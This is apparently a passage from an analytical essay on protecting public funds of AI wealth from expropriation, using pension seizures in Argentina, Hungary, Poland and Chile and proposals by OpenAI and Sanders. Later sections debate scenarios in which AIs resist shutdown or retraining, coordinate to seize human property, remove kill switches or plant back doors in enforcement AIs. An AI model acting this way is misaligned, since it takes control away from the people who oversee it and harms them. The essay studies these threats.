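Unlike Alaskans, owners of personal accounts do not have to wait for a legislature to approve the money. Argentina set up a system in 1994 that let workers choose to pay part of their wages into individual pension accounts, which private companies invested. By 2008 about 9.5 million people had accounts, although fewer than half were paying in regularly.

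The government had already interfered with these accounts once, during the financial crisis of 2001, when it pressed the pension companies to exchange their government bonds for new loans to the state. In 2002 it converted those loans from dollars into pesos, which were rapidly losing value. Workers still owned their accounts, but the loans that made up much of their holdings were now worth less.

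In October 2008 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed to abolish Argentina's private pension system. Congress agreed within a month. The state pension agency took over nearly $30 billion, more than half of it in Argentine government debt, and put it into a reserve fund. The law gave account holders credit for years of membership in the state system, rather than cash, and promised them benefits at least as good as before.

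Kirchner said she was protecting pensioners from the global stock market crash, and critics said she needed money for the large debt payments due the following year. Both explanations are plausible. The private funds had lost money in 2008, and their managers charged high fees. But in 2007 many workers had turned down a chance to move to the state system, and a government concerned only with protecting them could have offered that choice again.

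Keeping some investments abroad did not help the workers either. Creditors holding defaulted Argentine bonds persuaded a New York judge to freeze pension assets held there, arguing that the assets now effectively belonged to the state. An appeals court lifted the freeze in 2009, and the assets went to Argentina's government.

The former account holders ended up much like Harbor Fund residents when a new government takes their shares but keeps paying them. They still had a pension, but its value now depended on politicians. Argentina changed the rule for raising pensions with prices and wages in 2017, suspended it in 2019, and adopted new rules in 2021 and 2024. Each change mattered because inflation was high.

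Hungary and Poland also moved private pension savings to the state, as Argentina had. In 2010 Hungary's government told members of private pension funds that they would stop earning state pension rights if they stayed, and about 97 percent of them moved to the state system with their savings. Poland took about half of its private pension funds' assets in 2014, mainly government bonds, and canceled the bonds. Its constitutional court upheld the transfer, treating compulsory pension contributions as public money.

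Chile's accounts failed because their owners, rather than a ruler, took the money out. During the Covid-19 pandemic, legislators let workers make three early withdrawals, and about $50 billion left the system. People in urgent need were glad to have the money, but whatever they spent at 40 could no longer support them in old age.

These cases do not show that a state fund is safer than personal accounts. Alaska is in a rich country where retirement accounts have also survived, while Argentina had defaulted on its debts seven years before it took the pensions. The accounts that governments took were also vulnerable because the state had created them and required the contributions, workers could not withdraw the money, and a few regulated companies held it all. A government could move millions of people's savings at once by ordering those companies to transfer them.

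AI shares that a government places in Trump Accounts would have several of the same features. Owners would be better protected if they could choose which institution holds their shares and move them to another. But someone who can freely move an asset can usually sell it too, so stronger protection against the state makes poor owners more likely to sell early. A founder could let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares, although that would again lock the shares in an account a government could find.

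### How OpenAI's fund could fail

OpenAI's published terms deal mainly with erosion. Diversified investments in AI companies and their customers should let the fund grow with the industries that AI enriches, unlike a fixed payment. But OpenAI specifies no spending limit and no rule for reinvesting returns. The fund would also need protection against dilution. When a company issues new shares at a fair price, the fund holds a smaller percentage of a more valuable company, but its stake loses value if the company gives shares to its staff or sells them cheaply to insiders. Sanders's bill addresses this by making companies give the government an equal number of shares whenever they issue new ones.

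Expropriation would be simple if the government owned the fund, since there would be no private owner to compensate. Congress could merge the fund into the general budget by passing a law. A constitutional ban on spending the principal worked in Alaska, but a federal amendment needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and the approval of 38 states. OpenAI's proposal does not mention such an amendment.

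Capture is perhaps the most immediate danger, because the companies donating shares would help design the fund, and the government would hold shares in companies it regulates. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in whether it limits the release of an OpenAI model. If the fund's checks rose with OpenAI's share price, voters would have the same interest. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Nolan that neither OpenAI nor Sanders had settled basic questions such as how a dividend would reach households.

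Sanders's bill has more safeguards than OpenAI's outline. Commissioners could not own AI shares, have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving the commission. They would also have to publish how they voted. But they would still owe their jobs to politicians. Hawaii's judges chose politically connected trustees for Bishop's schools, and this proved costly.

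The purpose of OpenAI's proposed fund could drift immediately, since OpenAI says only that returns "could" go to citizens. A later government could spend the returns on data centers or defense and still say it was sharing AI's benefits with the public. Sanders's bill is stricter because it requires Congress to use money from the fund for direct payments and for a decent standard of living for everyone in the country. But it sets no minimum for the payments, so a later Congress could shift most of the money to health care, education or housing. The commissioners would manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but would have no duty to maintain the payments.

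OpenAI's proposed fund promises nobody a particular sum, so a government could cut the payments to zero without breaking a promise. To create a commitment that is harder to break, the terms would need to specify what share of the fund's returns residents receive and require payment without a yearly vote. They could also give residents a right to sue. Even then, Congress could repeal the law unless the residents' claim counted as private property or had constitutional protection.

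## Whether AI-run institutions would honor commitments to humans

Private title or a constitutional clause would protect the Harbor Fund's residents only if whoever later held power enforced it. Suppose AI systems ran the courts, the treasury and the police, and the economy no longer needed human work. Some writers think AI systems with goals of their own would still respect human property out of self-interest. Others think people could build AI that enforced the fund's deed more reliably than any human government. If the systems simply followed orders, the residents would depend on whoever gave the orders, much as beneficiaries always have.

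### Why AIs might protect human property

Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages, make contracts and own land or shares. He illustrates his reasoning with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make all other owners fear for their own property. People would then work and invest less, so even those who gained from the seizure would find less to buy.

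In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Assadi points to War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of seizing land and factories after the Russian Revolution. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures caused only part of this collapse.

AIs that owned property would have similar reasons for caution. Assadi imagines an economy with several generations of AI, in which the oldest AIs still work but expect newer models to replace them. If the newest AIs seized human property because humans no longer produced anything, the oldest could expect the same treatment once they were obsolete. They might demand higher pay, stop working or destroy the data centers they ran on. Humans could therefore be safe even if they lived entirely on what they owned.

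Patel compares humans in this position to American retirees. He estimates that workers with six-figure salaries give up about 20 percent of their income to support old people, because breaking the law or leaving the country would leave them worse off. The comparison is imperfect, since retirees vote and workers expect to retire themselves. One reader replied that groups rarely keep political power after losing economic power, citing Europe's aristocracy.

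Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs whose goals property helps them achieve, and on none of them being able to win alone. It also requires a transition slow enough for AIs to come to rely on human law. It would not apply to a single AI that quickly overtook everyone else, because that AI would have nobody to reassure.

In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, at 5 to 10 percent. Such an explosion requires software efficiency to double more than once each time total research effort doubles. He thought recent AI research was about as likely as not to have met this condition, but expected slower progress if AIs had to work with a fixed supply of chips and generate all their own data. Others consider rapid change more likely. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the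 philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of some kind of intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three.

Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights. He guessed that it would be about twice as high without those rights.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have legal rights, but for a different reason. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that built it. The company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and an AI that expects this has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other side does.

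The numbers in this table are invented to show how the dilemma works. The first number in each pair is the humans' payoff, and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides attack and receive a payoff of 1, although each would have received 3 from peace. A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it.

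Smaller bargains are easier to enforce. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might then sell computing power to an AI in exchange for a cure for a deadly disease. If future trade adds *T* to each side's payoff from peace, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner as long as

3 + *T* > 4

Trade makes peace possible for any *T* above 1, but it doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

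The weak point is how much AIs would gain from trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human work useful for longer than many people expect. An AI might be better than a person at both research and bookkeeping, but still hire the person to keep the books so it could spend more time on research. This arrangement makes sense only while AI labor is scarce. If another copy of the AI costs $1 an hour to run, nobody has a reason to pay a human bookkeeper more than that, and few people could live on that wage. *T* could then fall below 1.

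Assadi's proposal is meant to work even if AIs buy nothing from humans, because they would still need secure property among themselves. He also expects property rights to change how companies build AI. A company could recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to share their wages, so it would have more reason to make their goals match its own. Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given.

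Filan objected that if a company could make an AI hand over its wages, it could also make the AI respect human property, and the legal rights would add little. Assadi replied that later generations of AI might drift from the values of the first, and that property rights would protect people after the original training had stopped working.

### Could AIs take property from humans alone?

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if people did not lose their wealth quickly enough, AIs would eventually coordinate to seize it while respecting one another's property. He notes that groups with wealth but little power have often had their wealth seized.

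The English Reformation supports him and suggests that seizures mainly frighten owners who resemble the victims. The crown took a quarter or more of the country's productive land from the monasteries without destroying confidence in private property, and buyers were soon competing for the land. The seizures made people doubt the future of chantries, which were also religious endowments, but ordinary landowners had much less to fear. War Communism, by contrast, threatened nearly every owner.

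Assadi answers that the division between AIs and humans is only one of many possible divisions, and that companies and countries containing both would cut across it. He thinks denying AIs any rights would sharpen the division by giving them a common grievance. This is plausible, but a universal dividend would make humans easy to single out, because any fund that pays every human needs a list of them. Tudor England and French Syria both listed endowments before taking control of them.

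AIs could also distinguish between owners who work and owners who do not. Regular upgrades might keep some AIs useful indefinitely, so they would never be next to lose their property. Assadi raised this possibility himself and asked why humans could not be upgraded too. He added that even an excellent AI could become obsolete as tastes and business methods changed. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it. Filan is probably right, and the AIs with the least to fear from obsolescence would also be the most capable of seizing human property.

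AIs might also become so good at coordinating that they could easily replace the whole property system. Assadi doubts that better reasoning would be enough. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree if they cannot verify each other's strength or bind their future selves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that Amazon coordinates far better than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not rob the seller. That comparison depends on a government stronger than Amazon, and humans might not have a government stronger than the AIs.

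Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Suppose 200 groups of AIs each have a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take human property, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

One successful seizure would make the next one easier to justify. Assadi conceded that this was somewhat concerning, but thought other AIs might punish the offender to protect the system. Human safety would then depend on most AIs behaving well and on AIs policing each other.

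### Settlers, the Cherokee and Tasmania

Assadi argues that conquerors rarely take everything, even from much weaker peoples. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. But he told Filan that the Spanish kept Aztec royals in place because it made Mexico easier to govern. These cases show that owners who are useful to a conqueror can survive conquest, so they give little reassurance about owners who have nothing to offer.

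The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. By the 1820s they had a written constitution, many had adopted American farming methods, and treaties with the United States recognized their land. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson pressed ahead with removal, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west. Assadi calls removal irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly. Even if he is right, the Cherokee still lost their land, so property is not very secure when its safety depends on a stronger party correctly judging its own long-term interests.

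Assadi and Filan spent longer on Tasmania, which Assadi considers the clearest case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had few tools when British settlers arrived in the early 1800s. Assadi stressed the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system, and said the Tasmanians had no government the British could negotiate with. Filan pointed out that the gap between humans and AIs would presumably become as large. Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AIs to have lived under the same law for a long time by then.

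The British did negotiate with the Aboriginal Tasmanians. The settlers wanted grassland for sheep and had little need for Aboriginal labor, and years of fighting followed. From 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to leave, and the government settled them on Flinders Island. In an 1846 petition to Queen Victoria, some of them wrote that they had kept their side of an agreement with the governor. Only 47 still lived there when the government moved them again the next year. Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania today, although Assadi suggests that their people died out.

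The Tasmanians could make a bargain but could not enforce it, which supports Assadi's view that sharing a legal system matters. But the Cherokee had treaties and a favorable court ruling and could not enforce those either.

### Taking a share instead of everything

Under Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan for the Cherokee, as Assadi describes it, the government would teach them modern farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land, then press them to sell the rest. Assadi thinks the plan was economically rational, though he does not claim it was just. His argument therefore allows for very large losses, as long as the stronger side leaves the weaker side something.

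AIs could take a similar share through taxes, much as Sultan Qāytbāy collected rent from waqfs without changing anyone's title. If the Harbor Fund owed an annual tax of 3 percent on its shares, the residents' checks would fall from $2,000 to $500. Working AIs would not worry about a tax that applied only to owners who did no work. Such a tax would also look much less like theft than a seizure would, since human governments routinely tax property.

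Assadi sees little reason for AIs to fight humans over property, because AIs would come to own most things anyway by working and investing. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth. If their wealth grows by 5 percent a year after spending while AI wealth grows by 20 percent, the human share after 30 years will be

(0.9 × 1.05^30) / (0.9 × 1.05^30 + 0.1 × 1.20^30) ≈ 14%

After 50 years, people's share of the economy will be about 1 percent, even though nobody will have broken a law or taken anything from them, and they will be more than ten times as rich as when they started. Having such a small share might even protect them, because it might not be worth a political fight, as with Germany's church payments. But it would also leave people with little influence over an economy in which AIs could outbid them for land and energy.

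### Who enforces a property right

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that property rights depend on power. In practice, owning something often means a state or company has a record of it in a database. The record is valuable because police and courts will act on it. Economists usually take this enforcement for granted, but AI could change who controls it.

Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Trammell and Patel predict that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when AI replaces human labor, or to their heirs. Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from their assumptions, but he thinks several of them are implicit and unlikely to hold, including that people survive, own most of the capital and can still invest sensibly when machines far outthink them. He also doubts that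 anyone would respect a legal claim to a galaxy. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving it at the sea.

The criticism about ownership is fair. The essay describes future AI entrepreneurs as capital that people own and pass down, and does not seriously consider that AIs might own capital themselves. But Trammell and Patel were more careful about politics. They wrote that shocks to inherited wealth could disappear "if AI is used to lock in a more stable world" and that redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts", and they warned against assuming that democracy would survive by default. Their essay explores what would happen under one economic model, so it is not evidence that human property will last.

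Trammell and Patel suggest that people who do no useful work might still keep some power, because they may be able to destroy a great deal, for example by releasing an engineered virus. They think a society could deliberately keep some of this destructive power widely shared, much as people go to the gym now that their jobs no longer keep them fit.

Kulveit replied that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they would threaten a state that ran on machines less. The state would also have a reason to control or shrink a large population capable of causing havoc. The kill switches that Trammell and Ho describe would avoid the first problem because they would disable machines instead of people, but they would make the second problem worse, since AIs would have a strong motive to remove the switches.

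### How AI could make commitments last

AI might also make some commitments far more durable than any in the past. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution faithful to its founders' goals for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

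Every written deed leaves questions unanswered, so the institution would store its founders' values in a mind as well as in a document. This might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders. Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any differences. Suppose there are three copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, and a computer accepts whatever most of them contain. The chance of a wrong result is

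3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies it is about 0.001 percent. If the copies are in different places, one fire or earthquake cannot destroy them all.

The institution would also need AIs that carried out these values faithfully. An AI that learns from experience might gradually change its goals, so for an important decision the institution could start an unaltered copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask it what to do. It could also have several copies learn the facts in different ways and then vote. It could frequently test the AIs that do routine work and reset them to an earlier state between tasks.

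Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues list invasion, rebellion and the deaths of leaders among the reasons governments have fallen. Mehmed II's seizures of waqf land and Henry VIII's power to take chantries both ended when those rulers died. An AI government would face no succession problem, and its automated army would not mutiny. If it already had unchallenged economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from arming against it.

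These conditions are demanding. Developers would have to learn how to give AIs exactly the goals they intended, and countries with most of the world's economic and military power would have to agree to create and arm the institution. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but do not claim it is likely. They consider their arguments about storage and defense solid, but are less sure that the AIs' values would never drift. The Harbor Fund could not meet these conditions by itself, so it would need a place in a wider settlement with the power to defend it.

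MacAskill imagines such a settlement as a constitution. Its drafters would train an AGI to understand the text and want to enforce it, then give the AGI enough power to do so. They would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally restart the original to check that its successors had not drifted. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to decide what the U.S. Constitution means.

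MacAskill describes other changes that could preserve today's values or distribution of power. People might stop dying of old age, or choose their own preferences or their children's. If humans settled other star systems and each was easy to defend, the original division of territory could last indefinitely. He thinks such changes are likely enough to be worth influencing now, though he is not very confident that any of them will happen.

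This technology could also help rivals keep promises to one another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AIs to enforce a compromise. A government, AI companies and citizens might create such an AI to pay a dividend that none of them could later cancel alone. They would first have to solve the back door problem that Assadi raised.

### AI trustees trained on a founder's wishes

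Estate lawyers have proposed a smaller version of this idea. Trusts & Estates' *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee* describes a 2012 proposal for a program that would make the decisions a client would have made. Lawyers would collect the data for it by observing the client and using personality questionnaires and inkblot tests.

Modern language models make the idea more practical. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, suggests training an AI on a founder's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. One of his examples is Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help needy people in Marin County, California. The fortune grew enormously after she died, and the foundation managing it asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but the court refused. An AI trained on Buck's views could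 have predicted what she would have wanted, although nobody could have checked the prediction.

American law does not appear to let software serve as a trustee, because software is not a legal person and nobody can sue it. Murphy proposes appointing a company as trustee and requiring its human manager to follow the AI's directions. The manager could step in if the AI made an obvious mistake. A more cautious founder could let the AI advise a human trustee, who would make the final decision.

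Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* that English law allows AI only a supporting role. Trustees can delegate some tasks, but the law assumes they delegate to legal persons who can take responsibility. Brown also thinks trusteeship requires human judgment. In one case, a beneficiary entitled to 46/80 of a company's shares asked the trustees to transfer them. The court ordered a sale on the open market instead, because a controlling stake was worth more than 46/80 of the total value and the transfer would have been unfair to the other beneficiaries. The objection about responsibility is stronger than the one about judgment, because an AI can calculate the value of a controlling stake, and better models may weigh fairness as well as human trustees do.

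An AI trustee could help the Harbor Fund avoid some failures. It would not give contracts to friends or decide after sixty years that the residents would prefer a power station. But the person or company maintaining the AI might be able to retrain it, so the fund could be captured through its AI supplier instead of its trustees. A faithful AI trustee also could not stop a government from seizing the shares, because it would lack the military power that Finnveden and colleagues consider necessary to protect the founder's values.

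### Preserving a bad settlement

AI could preserve unjust terms as faithfully as fair ones. Stephen Girard's school in Philadelphia admitted Black students only after a long legal fight over his will. An AI trained on Girard's wishes would presumably have kept rejecting them. If the AI had also controlled the courts and police, opponents could not have overturned the policy in court.

An AI-enforced constitution could make a flawed settlement over AI wealth permanent. A fund that paid only American citizens, for example, might leave most of humanity with nothing. A fixed payment that seemed generous at first could become trivial, as the stipends of English schools did. Finnveden and colleagues note that an especially rigid institution could keep its AIs from considering arguments that might change their values, which would end progress in philosophy.

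Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, warns that AI could let the dead control the living through property that nobody can sell, and wants lawmakers to reconsider their weakening of the rule against perpetuities. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* warns that an AI version of a family's founder might never stop making decisions, though succession has always required one generation to stop so that the next could learn how.

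Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resistant to every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is a sensible compromise, but approved changes can still shrink a commitment, as lawful votes and vetoes shrank Alaska's dividend. A founder could protect the residents' minimum share more strongly than the other terms, or begin with a commitment of 20 or 30 years and extend it if it works. Finnveden and colleagues point out that institutions could become more stable in stages, which would give people time to discover mistakes before making anything permanent.

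### Which historical protections would remain

Past rulers often kept commitments because they needed the beneficiaries. Bonaparte paid priests to help him restore order, and Prussia resumed its payments to the Catholic Church when Bismarck needed Catholic votes. Humans would lose this protection if AI did all useful work and fighting. Patel argues that humans will begin the transition in a strong position, since they own the computers and capital, and early AIs will still need people for physical work. This gives humans a reason to negotiate early, but any agreement would need other support once they lost that advantage.

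Automated police could make courts much stronger or irrelevant, depending on which orders they obeyed. A court ruling protected Dartmouth College because state officials obeyed it, while Georgia's officials defied the ruling that favored the Cherokee. Such defiance would be difficult if automated police refused every unlawful order. If they obeyed only a president or a company, court rulings would have little effect. People would have to make that choice while they still controlled how the police were designed.

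After human influence declines, power might still be divided among rival AIs, companies and countries that could restrain one another. But rivals protect outsiders only when they have a reason to. Federal tax officials, for example, pressed Hawaii's Bishop estate to remove its trustees because they had tax law to enforce. Divided power would also make an AI-enforced constitution harder to establish. People cannot fully rely on both Assadi's argument, which works best when no AI can dominate the others, and the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which needs to dominate everyone.

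A shared stake in property is the protection most likely to last if humans can't enforce their claims. Buyers of English monastic land kept their titles through two changes of religion because so many powerful people were among them. If AIs held the same kinds of shares as the Harbor Fund, under the same law, an attack on the fund could threaten their holdings too. AIs would have much less reason to defend a special account that only humans could hold.

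England's chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, show how such a stake can disappear. The dead could not work, vote, fight or sue, but living people honored the endowments for centuries, partly because they expected to die and need prayers themselves. In 1547 a government that no longer believed in purgatory took the property and compensated the priests but not the dead. Assadi's AIs would protect idle human owners for as long as they expected to become idle owners themselves. If the AIs stopped expecting that, humans would need some other protection.
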